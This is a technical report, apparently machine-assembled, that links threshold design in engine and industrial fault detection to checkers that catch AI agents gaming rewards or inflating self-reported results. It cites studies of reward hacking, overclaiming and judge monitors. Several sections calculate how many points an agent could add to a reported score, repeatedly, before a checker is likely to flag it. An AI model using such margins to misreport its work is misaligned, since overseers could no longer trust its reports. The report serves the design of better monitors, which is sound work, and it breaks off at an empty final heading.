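# Detection thresholds under model mismatch, and the reward gaming they leave undetected

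## What do a detection threshold and model mismatch mean?

A detection threshold is the size of discrepancy at which a checker raises an alarm. The checker contains a model of what honest work or healthy machinery should produce. It subtracts the model's prediction from the reported or measured value to get a difference that engineers call the residual, then compares the residual with the threshold. Model mismatch is a systematic difference between the model's predictions and what honest work or healthy machinery actually produces. Control engineers have long dealt with it when looking for broken sensors. AI developers face it now because language models write code, run experiments and report their own results, and someone has to decide which reports to accept.

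No model is exact, so a designer who wants to avoid flagging honest work has to tolerate some deviation from the model's predictions. A falsification small enough to stay within that tolerance also passes. The margin is the range of falsification that a checker flags no more often than it flags honest work, or only rarely.

### A sensor and a model of an engine

To check a pressure sensor in a jet engine, software sends the engine's control commands to a mathematical model of the engine and computes the expected pressure. The residual is the sensor's reading minus that prediction. *Aircraft Engine Sensor/Actuator/Component Fault Diagnosis Using a Bank of Kalman Filters* (Kobayashi, 2003) describes the usual method as generating residuals and then comparing them with thresholds. With several sensors, the software divides each residual by the normal scatter of its sensor, squares the results,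 adds them up and compares the sum with the threshold.

Two things can go wrong. A false alarm flags a healthy sensor; a miss lets a faulty one through.

Kobayashi and Simon (2004), in *Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters*, measured this for a simulated airliner engine with seven sensors. The sensors' random scatter had a standard deviation of 0.25% to 0.75% of the reading at full power. The smallest constant error that the system could attribute to the correct sensor was between 1.6% and 6.7%, depending on the sensor and the power setting. In the worst case, the pressure at the combustor inlet, this error was about 13 times the scatter. Identifying the faulty sensor takes more evidence than detecting that something is wrong, so a smaller error might still have raised an alarm. Lower thresholds would catch smaller errors, but Kobayashi and Simon warn that they may also cause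 more false alarms.

### A reported score and a rerun

Suppose an AI agent (a language model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor) reports 80% accuracy for a program it built. The checker runs the program on held-out data, which the agent never had, and gets 74%. The residual is 6 points, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 5 points but not if it is 10.

Chance accounts for only a small part of the gap an honest agent should expect between its estimated score and its held-out score. If the held-out set has 400 items and the agent's true accuracy is 80%, chance moves the measured score by about 2 points (the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400)). In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents' own estimates during a run overstated their performance on hidden cases by 25 points. Even agents that had their scores on the development cases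 overestimated by 18.5 points, and on those tasks the development scores were 20.4 points higher than the hidden scores.

So an agent that honestly reports its development score may have a residual of about 20 points. A checker with a 5-point threshold would flag many such agents. A 25-point threshold would let most of them pass, but an agent whose program does equally well on both sets could then inflate its reported score by about 25 points without being flagged.

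### Noise averages out and mismatch does not

The residual of an honest report is *b* + *e*, where *b* is the mismatch, which is the same every time, and *e* is random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging *n* independent repetitions reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. For example, averaging a hundred readings cuts a scatter of 0.5% to 0.05%, which measures a constant offset of 0.3% more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

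Kobayashi notes that engineers can average sensor readings over time to reduce the effects of noise, and that engine behaviour missing from the model can look like a fault. *Dynamic threshold generators for robust fault detection in linear systems* says that model uncertainty is often the main source of nonzero residuals. Garimella, in *An adaptive robust framework for model-based fault detection*, traces mismatch to parameters that the designer knows only roughly and to dynamics that the model leaves out. Engines also change with age. As blades and casings wear, an engine behaves less like the model of it when new. Kobayashi and Simon write that this has an effect like adding small biases to all the sensors. At the highest power setting they tested, a shift of only 0.3% in the engine's ten health parameters (the efficiency and flow capacity of five components) brought their system to the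 edge of an alarm.

Mismatch can raise or lower the smallest fault a checker can detect. When Kobayashi and Simon left that 0.3% shift in place and repeated their tests, the smallest error they could isolate rose for some sensors and fell for others. In one case, the system attributed a speed sensor fault to an engine component or actuator. An offset can push a residual towards the threshold or away from it, and the designer seldom knows which way it will push.

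The random error in reported scores comes from seeds, sampling and the finite test set, and more runs reduce it. *RECLAIM* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. When the metric is random, its top score of 10 requires a fixed seed or an average, and a single unseeded draw that falls within the accepted range gets 9. But reruns don't remove a difference in difficulty between the development data and the held-out data.

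### What moving the threshold does

In one simulated run without any sensor or actuator fault, all eleven of Kobayashi's fault indicators crossed a threshold of one. He could raise the threshold or smooth the signals, but either change risked missing real faults. For sensor faults, he compromised by declaring a fault when three consecutive ten-second averages exceeded one, or when the unaveraged signal exceeded two. The first rule takes at least 30 seconds to detect a fault.

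*Observer-Based Fault Detection Schemes for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Ding, Frank and Ding, 2002) describes the extreme choice of setting the threshold at the largest residual that disturbances and model error could ever produce. This eliminates false alarms but misses more faults, especially when the errors rarely reach their maximum.

The trade-off is easy to compute in an idealized case. Suppose honest residuals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a particular falsification shifts the mean to 2.

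| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 0.16 |

If a mismatch of one unit affects some honest work, that work triggers alarms 15.9% of the time at a threshold of 2. The designer must raise the threshold to 3 to bring that rate back to 2.3%. At the higher threshold, when the model fits the job, the checker catches the same falsification 15.9% of the time instead of half the time.

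The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies over all its values. *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric* (Simon, 2010) uses it to compare engine fault detectors without first fixing a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. But anyone who deploys a checker has to pick one point on the curve, so *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives both the AUC and the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

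Youden's index, J, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate at a single point, as in the last column above. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a checker that flags honest work more often than false work.

"False positive" means different things in work on detectors and work on verifiers. For Simon, it is a healthy engine that sets off the alarm, because a detector looks for faults. A verifier looks for correct answers, so in papers on verifiers a false positive is a wrong answer that passes. From here on, this report uses "false alarm" and "miss", whatever terms the source uses.

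| Event | Name used here | Papers on detectors | Papers on verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags honest or correct work | False alarm | False positive | False negative |
| Checker accepts falsified or incorrect work | Miss | False negative | False positive |

J is the same under either convention, since it equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers of answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.50.

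J is an average, so it can hide where the misses are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a weak test suite that still separates right from wrong programs overall. Close to half of the reward that leaked past its tests went to programs with real bugs, and those bugs clustered on tasks that one could have predicted.

### What AI checkers look for

Reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, means getting reward or a passing verdict without doing the intended task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a language model, excludes ordinary errors and unfinished work from the definition unless the model uses them to influence the evaluation. A related problem is the falsified outcome report, in which the agent claims a result that its work did not produce. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions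 in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found.

Such reports need not contain an invented number. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined a benchmark of AI research agents in which only 21 of 135 submissions had passed an integrity check. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A checker that only searched the files for a matching number accepted 87% to 95% of these. A stricter checker, which also matched the context, was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But human annotators could trace many of the claims it did not certify, 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so treating uncertified claims as false would mostly flag traceable ones.

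Test suites are the commonest checkers for code. They run a program on chosen inputs, and they miss whatever goes wrong on the others.

A judge model is a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict or a score. The judge in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) rates responses from 0, a straightforward attempt, to 10. A 5 means a partial answer with elements that seem aimed at the evaluation, and a 7 means little genuine attempt. Somebody still has to choose the score at which to act. A judge's performance also depends on what it can see. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), Bercovich, Segal and colleagues found that a judge's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.92 when they removed the agent's written reasoning from the record.

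Developers also combine the two. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge inspected code that had already passed the tests, and submissions it classed as successful hacks earned no reward. A legitimate solution that the judge mistook for a hack would lose its whole reward.

Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states and estimate, for example, whether it is being deceptive. A rerun repeats the work without examining the model. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement, the rerun deletes the agent's results and executes its code on a new machine. This exposes a reported number that the code never produced, but not code that measures the wrong thing.

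### When the checker's verdict becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several responses to a problem, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. In a common version, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with a positive result more likely. If the checker accepts two responses out of eight, each of those two gets about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. A wrong response that the checker accepts gets the same +1.7 as a right one. In Gupta and Joshi's error model, when errors depend only on whether a response is right, a correct response earns J more reward on average than an incorrect one. If the checker accepts enough wrong responses, reward can rise while correctness falls, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley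 and Lin, 2026) treats as the signature of reward hacking.

The engine example is a poor guide here because an optimizing party, unlike a failing pressure sensor, behaves differently depending on where the engineers put the threshold. Either it chooses to stay below the threshold, or training selects the behaviour that did, which requires no intent. In an audit of 4,352 agent runs, *Occamy-1.0* confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. The report attributes them mainly to exploitable defects in the task data and the evaluation rather than to strategic deception by the model.

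Selection also affects the two sources of error differently. As Gupta and Joshi explain, a model can learn to trigger a checker's systematic errors but not its random ones, which have no pattern to learn. The average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome of training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experiments.

Optimization also makes a ROC curve less reliable. Simon warns that the curve depends on the mix of fault sizes in the test data, because large faults are easier to detect. In an engine, wear and accidents determine that mix, so adjusting the threshold doesn't change it. Under optimization, the mix can change in response to the threshold, so a detection rate measured before training may be too high for falsifications produced afterward.

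## How wide must a threshold be when the model is wrong, and what does it hide?

A detection rate depends on which faults occur, and a designer rarely knows that in advance. Control engineers dealing with model mismatch often start instead from the smallest fault that is certain to raise an alarm. To find its size they need a bound on the mismatch, and the smallest such fault is about twice that bound.

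### The smallest fault that must raise an alarm

An observer is a model that runs alongside the machine, like the engine model in the previous section, but it also uses each residual to correct itself so that it doesn't drift away. Rostampour, Ferrari and Keviczky (2017), in *A Set Based Probabilistic Approach to Threshold Design for Optimal Fault Detection*, use an observer whose residual *r* follows a simple rule:

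*r*(next) = λ*r* + δ + φ

δ is the prediction error from noise and model mismatch combined, and φ is the effect of the fault. The designer chooses λ. The simulation uses 0.85, so 85% of each residual carries over into the next.

If δ always stays between −*D* and *D*, the residual without a fault can never exceed *D* + λ*D* + λ²*D* + …, which adds up to *D*/(1 − λ), or 6.7*D* when λ is 0.85. A threshold at that value produces no false alarms. A constant fault φ adds φ/(1 − λ) to the residual once it has settled. In the worst case, δ stays at −*D* and the residual is only (φ − *D*)/(1 − λ), which exceeds the threshold only if φ is greater than 2*D*.

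The mismatch therefore raises the threshold by one *D* and can also cancel another *D* of the fault. Rostampour and colleagues point out that a fault can easily stay hidden when the uncertainty has a similar size and the opposite direction. A fault smaller than 2*D* may still raise an alarm, depending on the mismatch. Any fault raises one if the mismatch is at its upper bound, but faults up to *D* go undetected if the mismatch is zero.

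The filter setting λ cancels out of the result because it amplifies a constant mismatch and a constant fault equally. Filtering helps when the two differ, for example in how fast they vary. *Robust Multivariate Detection and Estimation with Fault Frequency Content Information* (Dong, Pan and colleagues, 2023) designs filters for faults in known frequency ranges, with a threshold rule that guarantees both a false-alarm rate and a detection rate. But a constant offset in a sensor and a constant offset in the model of that sensor produce the same residual, so no filter applied to that residual can separate them.

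Random noise usually has no firm bound, so the designer adds an allowance for it to the threshold. Suppose the honest residual is *b* + *e*, where the mismatch *b* lies between −*B* and *B* and the noise *e* is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A falsification *f* adds to this residual. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the threshold must be *B* + 2.33σ, because the noise exceeds 2.33σ only 1% of the time. Whatever the mismatch, *f* must be at least 2*B* + (2.33 + 1.28)σ to guarantee detection at least 90% of the time.

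### A single reported score

In the earlier example of an AI agent that reports a score and a checker that reruns its work, suppose the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 1 point. Honest reports can also differ from the rerun by up to 2 points in either direction, perhaps because the checker's test items are slightly harder or easier than the agent's. The checker is meant to catch only inflated scores, so it raises an alarm only when the residual is large and positive.

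The honest agent most likely to be flagged has a mismatch of +2. To flag it no more than 1% of the time, the checker needs a threshold of 2 + 2.33 = 4.33 points. The gaming this threshold detects depends on the true mismatch, which the checker doesn't know.

| True mismatch | False-alarm rate | Inflation with a 1% chance of an alarm | Inflation with a 90% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 points | 1% | 0 points | 3.6 points |
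| 0 | 0.0008% | 2 points | 5.6 points |
| −2 points | practically 0 | 4 points | 7.6 points |

An agent with no mismatch can add 2 points to its score and run the same 1% risk of an alarm as an honest agent whose rerun was unusually hard. With a mismatch of −2, it can add 4. These margins are per report, so an agent that files many reports can gain them repeatedly. If the checker's model were exact, the threshold would be 2.33 and an inflation of 3.6 points would have a 90% chance of raising an alarm.

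A mismatch with a known average is less of a problem, because the checker can subtract the average. The main problem is how widely the mismatch can vary. In the score example, mismatch without gaming ranges from −2 to +2, and this 4-point width equals the difference between 7.6 and 3.6.

The OWE-Bench agents in the previous section had development scores about 20 points above their hidden scores. Suppose honest mismatch can lie anywhere from 0 to 20 points, depending on how well a program carries over to new data, and the noise is 2 points. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is then 24.7 points. An agent whose program scores equally well on both sets would have to inflate its score by 27 points before the checker had a 90% chance of flagging it.

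### The threshold selector

*Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection* (Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, 1988) presents a design tool based on this kind of reasoning, called the threshold selector. It is an inequality whose solutions are the sensor failures that a detector can detect. The condition φ > 2*D* above is about the simplest such inequality, whereas the threshold selector takes into account a bound on the modelling errors, the properties of the noise, the speed of the detector's filters, and the kinds of command and failure signals that the designer expects. From these it gives the best threshold and the size of the smallest detectable failure.

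The same engineers had introduced the idea in *Robust Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation for Sensor Failures* (1985), with formulas for systems with one input and one output. In 1988 they applied it to a jet engine with several inputs and outputs and reported improvements over earlier studies.

By calculating the smallest detectable failure, a designer can learn what a detector will miss before installing it. If that failure is larger than the operator can tolerate, lowering the threshold only replaces misses with false alarms, so someone has to improve the model or the sensors.

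### Thresholds that follow the operating point

The threshold selector takes command signals into account because many model errors grow with the command. Suppose a model is uncertain by 10% about a machine's response. Without any fault, a command that should produce an output of 10 may produce anything from 9 to 11, and one that should produce 100 may produce anything from 90 to 110. A fixed threshold has to be 10 to avoid false alarms at the high setting. It then misses a fault of 5 at the low setting, where model error never exceeds 1.

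An adaptive threshold changes with the operating conditions. One way to build it is with an interval observer, which runs the model over the range of plausible parameter values and gives an upper and a lower prediction at each moment. A measurement outside that band raises an alarm. In the example above, the band narrows from ±10 at the high setting to ±1 at the low one, so the smallest fault guaranteed to raise an alarm falls from 20 to 2.

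Ding and colleagues derive a threshold that adds a constant term, which covers outside disturbances, to a term proportional to the size of the input signal. The designer calculates both coefficients in advance from the assumed model error, and the software measures the input while the machine runs. If the disturbance term is 1.1 and the input coefficient is 0.1, the threshold is 1.1 for a machine at rest and 3.1 for an input of size 20.

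All this assumes that someone knows how wrong the model can be. Rostampour and colleagues write that tight bounds are seldom known in practice, and that users choose excessively high ones. Bask and Johansson (2005), in *Linear Optimization of Parameters in Dynamic Threshold Generators*, estimate the bounds from data instead. A dynamic threshold generator is a second small model that runs beside the observer and continually computes the threshold. Engineers had been tuning its parameters by hand. Bask and Johansson use an optimization program to find parameters that keep the threshold above the residual throughout a fault-free recording, but as close to it as possible.

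The generator was fitted to 450 seconds of data from a temperature sensor in a turbofan engine. In a test on separate data, random noise was added to the sensor's signal to simulate a fault, and the alarm came 1.1 seconds later. *Dynamic threshold generators for fault detection in uncertain systems* applies the same approach to clogged valves in a flotation plant. In simulations with measured data, it detected the faults without false alarms. Fitting guarantees only that the data used for it would not have raised an alarm. An operating condition missing from those 450 seconds could still take the residual over the threshold, even without a fault.

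The observer in the engine example contains an integrator, which accumulates past residuals and feeds them back until the residual returns to zero, even when the model is wrong. A constant mismatch therefore disappears from the residual, and the threshold can be tighter. But a constant sensor offset would disappear too. This design suited Bask and Johansson, who wanted to detect a sensor that had become noisier. A checker built the same way would gradually accept any falsification that stayed the same size.

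A similar worry applies to thresholds and models that are continually updated from data. *Data model-based sensor fault diagnosis algorithm for closed-loop control systems* reports that a method that calculates thresholds from past sensor data cut the smallest detectable fault in an aircraft engine by 39% and kept the false-alarm rate low. The method also updates its model of the engine from sensor data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the thresholds. A model that learns from recent readings may also treat a slowly growing fault as normal.

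### Fewest misses at a fixed false-alarm rate

An adaptive threshold takes the residual as given, whereas Ding and colleagues also optimize the filter that produces it. Their filter rescales the residual so that the maximum effect of disturbances and mismatch is the same at every frequency. This gives less weight to frequencies where the model is poor than to those where it is good. They prove that this filter detects every fault that any other filter would, provided each filter has the threshold appropriate to it. The best filter doesn't depend on the size of disturbance and mismatch the designer assumes, so changing that assumption later affects only the threshold.

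Ding and colleagues describe this as minimizing misses for a given false-alarm rate, but they hold an index fixed, not a rate. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the chosen threshold to the threshold that rules out false alarms. A threshold half as high as that one gives an index of 0.5 whether honest residuals reach it every day or once in ten years.

Feedback makes the filter harder to design because a controller that corrects for a fault also makes it less visible. In *Certification Analysis for a Model-Based UAV Fault Detection System*, Hu and Seiler simulated an aileron fault that grew to as much as 5 degrees on a small drone in flight. The autopilot compensated so well that the fault had little effect on the drone's motion. In *Optimal Fault Detection for Closed-Loop Linear Uncertain Systems*, Classens, Ickenroth and colleagues design filters for the worst case in systems with and without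 feedback, but they still describe distinguishing faults from disturbances and model uncertainty as a challenge.

To fix an actual false-alarm rate, the designer needs the probability distribution of honest residuals. Shang, Ding and Ye's *Distributionally robust fault detection design and assessment for dynamical systems* (2021) assumes only that this distribution belongs to a certain set, and maximizes detectability while limiting the false-alarm rate for every distribution in the set. The set might contain, for example, all distributions with a given mean and variance. *From Generalized Gauss Bounds to Distributionally Robust Fault Detection with Unimodality Information* (2021) also assumes that the distribution has a single peak.

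Classical inequalities show how much these assumptions are worth. Here is the threshold that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% when deviations in both directions count:

| What the designer knows about the noise | Threshold in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Only its mean and standard deviation (Chebyshev's inequality) | 10 |
| Also that it has a single peak, at the mean (Gauss's inequality) | 6.7 |
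| That it is normal | 2.6 |

Not knowing the noise distribution can therefore require a much wider threshold, even when the noise is small. In the score example, a checker based only on the standard deviation of the noise would need a threshold of about 12 points instead of 4.33.

The designer may also be uncertain about the faults. The likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are if a failure has occurred with how probable they are if it hasn't. For a given false-alarm rate, no other test misses fewer failures, but using it requires knowing the distribution of the residuals after a failure. In *Failure Detection with Likelihood Ratio Tests and Uncertain Probabilities*, Ben-Haim, Zacksenhouse and colleagues (2014) consider a designer who can only guess at this distribution and doesn't know how wrong the guess might be. They calculate how far off the guess could be before the test's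 result would change. Raising the threshold makes a result of "no failure" more robust to such errors and a result of "failure" less robust.

The test used a threshold of 100 on the log-likelihood ratio and a guess that a failure would roughly triple the scatter of the residuals. In 55 hours of pressure readings from an industrial device that was supposedly working normally, it declared a failure in several periods. Those may have been false alarms, but the data include no confirmed failure, so we can't tell from the recording.

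### False alarms from the worst healthy machine

Aviation has a strong reason to calculate worst-case false alarm rates. Flight control electronics on commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Manufacturers meet this requirement mostly by installing duplicate hardware and comparing the copies. A mathematical model could replace some of the duplicates and save weight, but an error in the model could then cause a failure, and a certifying authority will want to know how often that could happen.

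*Worst-Case False Alarm Analysis of Fault Detection Systems* (Hu and Seiler, 2014) calculates the highest false-alarm probability of any healthy aircraft whose behaviour differs from the model by no more than a specified amount. The analysis considers steady flight, in which the pilot or autopilot commands no manoeuvre and a healthy aircraft's residuals average zero. Mismatch then changes the spread of the residuals but not their average, unlike the offset in the score example, which shifted the average. The worst healthy aircraft is therefore the one with the largest residual variance, and engineers already had methods for bounding that variance.

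A second step converts the false-alarm probability for one measurement into a probability for an hour of flight. If the worst-case probability of a false alarm at one measurement is *P*, the probability of at least one false alarm over *N* measurements is at most 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*. This holds even when successive residuals are correlated, provided they are normally distributed with mean zero.

In their example, a detector checks the ailerons 100 times a second, or 360,000 times an hour, and the aircraft's response to the ailerons may differ from the model by 10% in either direction. The worst case is a response 10% stronger than the model's. At the threshold they chose, the calculated hourly false-alarm probabilities are on the order of one in a million. A sharper bound in the paper, which uses the correlation between residuals, needs an extra condition, as Hu later noted, but the simpler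 bound above does not.

With so many measurements, a small error in the model has a large effect. For a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour, the simple bound gives a threshold of 5.55 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for a single measurement. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the model assumes and the measurements are independent, the hourly false-alarm probability rises from 1% to about 15%. The designer can prevent this by raising the threshold 10%, but a fault must then be larger to raise an alarm.

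Testing can't easily replace the calculation. Hu and Seiler estimate that confirming an hourly false-alarm probability of about 1% would take at least a thousand one-hour experiments, but their drone could fly for only about 20 minutes at a time.

### Are worst-case thresholds too cautious?

Rostampour and colleagues think conventional thresholds are wider than they need to be. These thresholds limit either the overall size of the residuals or each residual separately, which amounts to enclosing all honest residuals in a ball or a box. The honest residuals may fill only an irregular part of that space, and a fault that lands in the empty part goes undetected. The space also has to include combinations of errors that almost never occur. Rostampour and colleagues propose giving up the guarantee of zero false alarms and drawing a tighter region around simulated or recorded honest residuals,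 with a small probability, chosen by the designer, that an honest residual falls outside it.

They tested this in a simulation of three connected water tanks with uncertain dimensions and flow rates. Before the fault, the tighter region had on average no more than about 57% of the volume of the box. Because the region has three dimensions, shrinking the box by only 17% along each side would give the same reduction. The detector caught a 30% loss of flow from one pump and raised no false alarm in the 200 time steps before it. Those 200 steps are weak evidence for a low false-alarm rate. If the rate were 1% per step and the steps were independent, a run without alarms would still happen 13% of the time.

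The argument for caution is that a tighter threshold raises false alarms on honest work done in unusual conditions. Hu and Seiler's drone flights give this some support. They fitted a statistical model of the noise to one 20-second flight without faults, then compared its predictions with five more such flights. The false-alarm rate stayed within the predicted bounds at low thresholds but exceeded them at high ones, because large residuals were more common than a normal distribution allows. They suspect that sharp banking manoeuvres were responsible, although they had not yet flown the gentler flights that would test this. The bounds also rest on the result that Hu later qualified, but a separate check of the noise in the roll-rate residual pointed to the same excess of large values. If Hu and Seiler are right about the manoeuvres, a threshold set from ordinary flight would raise most of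 its false alarms when a healthy aircraft is manoeuvring hard.

In the score example, suppose that 95% of honest jobs have no mismatch and the other 5%, which are unusual, have a mismatch of 2 points. A checker that needs a 1% false-alarm rate only on average can lower its threshold from 4.33 to 2.95. An inflation of 4.2 points on an ordinary job then has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, whereas the worst-case threshold required 5.6 points for the same chance. But the checker now flags 17% of honest reports on unusual jobs and 0.16% of those on ordinary jobs, so about 85% of the false alarms fall on the unusual jobs.

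An adaptive threshold avoids most of this conflict if the checker can recognize the unusual jobs. With a threshold of 2.33 points for ordinary jobs and 4.33 for unusual ones, honest agents face a 1% false-alarm rate on both, and an inflation of 3.6 points has a 90% chance of raising an alarm on either. The checker must classify the jobs itself, because an agent that could label its own work would gain 2 points of tolerance by calling an ordinary job unusual.

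When nobody can tell unusual jobs from ordinary ones beforehand, the choice of threshold depends on what happens to an agent after an alarm. A 17% false-alarm rate on unusual jobs may be acceptable if an alarm leads to another rerun under conditions closer to the agent's own. If the checker instead rejects the report, that rate is much harder to defend, and the wider threshold is the better choice, even though it misses a 2-point inflation on an ordinary job 99% of the time.

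## How much can be gained below the threshold, and does more data help?

An agent that gains 2 points on one report can try the same on the next hundred, and a falsified sensor can push a machine a little further off course at every reading. The designer of a checker therefore needs to know how much can build up without triggering an alarm. More reports also give the checker more evidence, which keeps the undetected total small if honest residuals contain only noise, but a constant mismatch cancels most of this benefit.

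### The worst deviation without an alarm

Controllers in waterworks and power grids read sensors and adjust valves, pumps and generators. Someone who alters a sensor's signal can make the controller do damage, so engineers use model-based detectors here too. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) examines how to evaluate such a detector.

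They worked with a room-sized water treatment plant and began with a simple linear model of the water's acidity. A detector that kept a running sum of the residuals caught every falsification they tried, so its ROC curve would have looked perfect. They then assumed an opponent who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and keeps each falsification just small enough to avoid an alarm. The detection rate against this opponent is zero at every threshold, so an ROC curve no longer distinguishes good detectors from bad ones.

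How much this opponent can achieve still depends on the detector. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot the largest deviation that an undetected opponent can cause per unit of time against the mean time between false alarms. A designer can use the plot to see how much the worst-case damage grows as false alarms become rarer. They use the time between false alarms because, with many readings an hour, even a low rate per reading can mean frequent alarms. Some detectors also accumulate more evidence before each decision, so false-alarm rates per decision aren't directly comparable.

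By this measure, a better model helps a lot. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes. The opponent needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low against the most detailed nonlinear model, compared with less than three against a simpler nonlinear model or a linear one. No model prevented it indefinitely. In a simulated power grid, a model that used the control commands as well as past measurements cut the worst frequency deviation by about a factor of ten. With traffic recorded at a large American water utility, modelling two closely correlated signals together also reduced the worst case if the opponent controlled only one of them.

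The bounds below assume that the checker has some measurement of its own, such as a rerun on data the agent never had. Without one, the threshold is irrelevant. As Urbina and colleagues point out, an opponent who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep the residual at zero, apart from noise, while driving the machine to any state they like.

### Detectors with and without memory

Murguia and Ruths (2017) compare two common detectors in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*. Both combine the residuals of *m* sensors into a squared distance, much as in the jet engine example, but also account for correlations between the residuals. The distance is *z* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*, where *r* lists the residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the model is exact and there are no faults or attacks, *z* averages *m*.

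The chi-squared detector, named after the distribution that honest values of *z* follow, looks at one reading at a time:

alarm if *z*ₖ > α

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − *b*), with an alarm if *S*ₖ > τ

The total resets to zero after an alarm. The detector subtracts the bias *b* at each reading, and *b* has to exceed *m*. Otherwise the total climbs during honest operation and eventually crosses any threshold.

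To compare the detectors fairly, Murguia and Ruths tune them to the same false-alarm rate. For the chi-squared detector, α follows directly from the distribution. The CUSUM has no exact formula, so they divide the possible values of *S* into small steps and calculate how long *S* takes to reach τ when there is no attack. When they aimed for a false-alarm rate of 2%, simulations gave between 1.8% and 2.0%.

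They then calculate how far an opponent with full knowledge could shift the system's estimate of its own state without raising an alarm. With the chi-squared detector, the bound is proportional to √α, because the opponent can use the whole threshold at every reading. With the CUSUM, it is proportional to √*b* in the long run. Once the opponent has used up τ, any *z* above *b* raises an alarm unless smaller values have first lowered the running sum. In a stable system, the effect of the initial jump dies away. The long-run bounds therefore differ by a factor of √(α/*b*).

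With two sensors and *b* close to its minimum of 2, this factor is about 1.5 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 2.1 at 1%. The chi-squared detector would match the CUSUM only at a false-alarm rate of about 37%. In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, Murguia and Ruths chose *b* = 6, twice the minimum, and the factor was 1.28. Lowering *b* to 3.15 would have raised the factor to 1.77, but keeping false alarms at 2% would then have required raising τ from 4.1 to 12.3, which allows a larger jump at the start.

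Urbina and colleagues found the same ordering in their experiments, using a CUSUM that adds up absolute residuals. In one experiment, the opponent falsified the level reading of a water tank, which overflows if the true level rises 0.3 metres above the reported one. The memoryless test prevented an overflow only at thresholds that produced a large number of false alarms. The CUSUM prevented it with a mean time of 170 minutes between false alarms, though this is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, enough for only about three false alarms. The memoryless test did better only in the grid simulation, at extremely low thresholds that produced false alarms every few seconds. Most of the detectors in the earlier papers they surveyed had no memory.

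These comparisons leave out systematic mismatch. Suppose one sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the model may also be off by a constant of up to 2 in either direction. With honest behavior, the average of *z* can then be as high as 1 + 2² = 5, so *b* must exceed 5 rather than 1. The largest residual that someone could sustain without an alarm changes as follows.

| | Chi-squared, 1% false alarms | CUSUM, long run |
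|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 2.6 | Just over 1 |
| Constant mismatch of up to 2 | 4.3 | Just over 2.2 |

Memory still helps, but the CUSUM with a mismatched model permits nearly as much as the memoryless detector with an exact one.

The bounds also depend on the machine. If it returns to rest on its own, a constant falsification moves it by a limited amount. Murguia and Ruths note that the error can grow without limit under either detector if the machine is unstable. A running total of inflated scores lies between these cases, because the gain from one report does not fade before the next.

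A bound that assumes the opponent sets off no alarms can also be too low. Honest work sets off alarms occasionally, so an opponent who does so equally often doesn't stand out. Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, found that such an opponent can cause larger deviations than one who sets off none, and that the difference matters most when false alarms are frequent. They grade a detector by its "transparency", the percentage of the maximum possible damage that an opponent can still do with the detector in place. For a simulated mass on a spring, reducing transparency to an acceptable level could require a threshold so low that a false alarm came every 30 readings, or every 1.5 seconds, which few operators would tolerate.

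### A hundred reports

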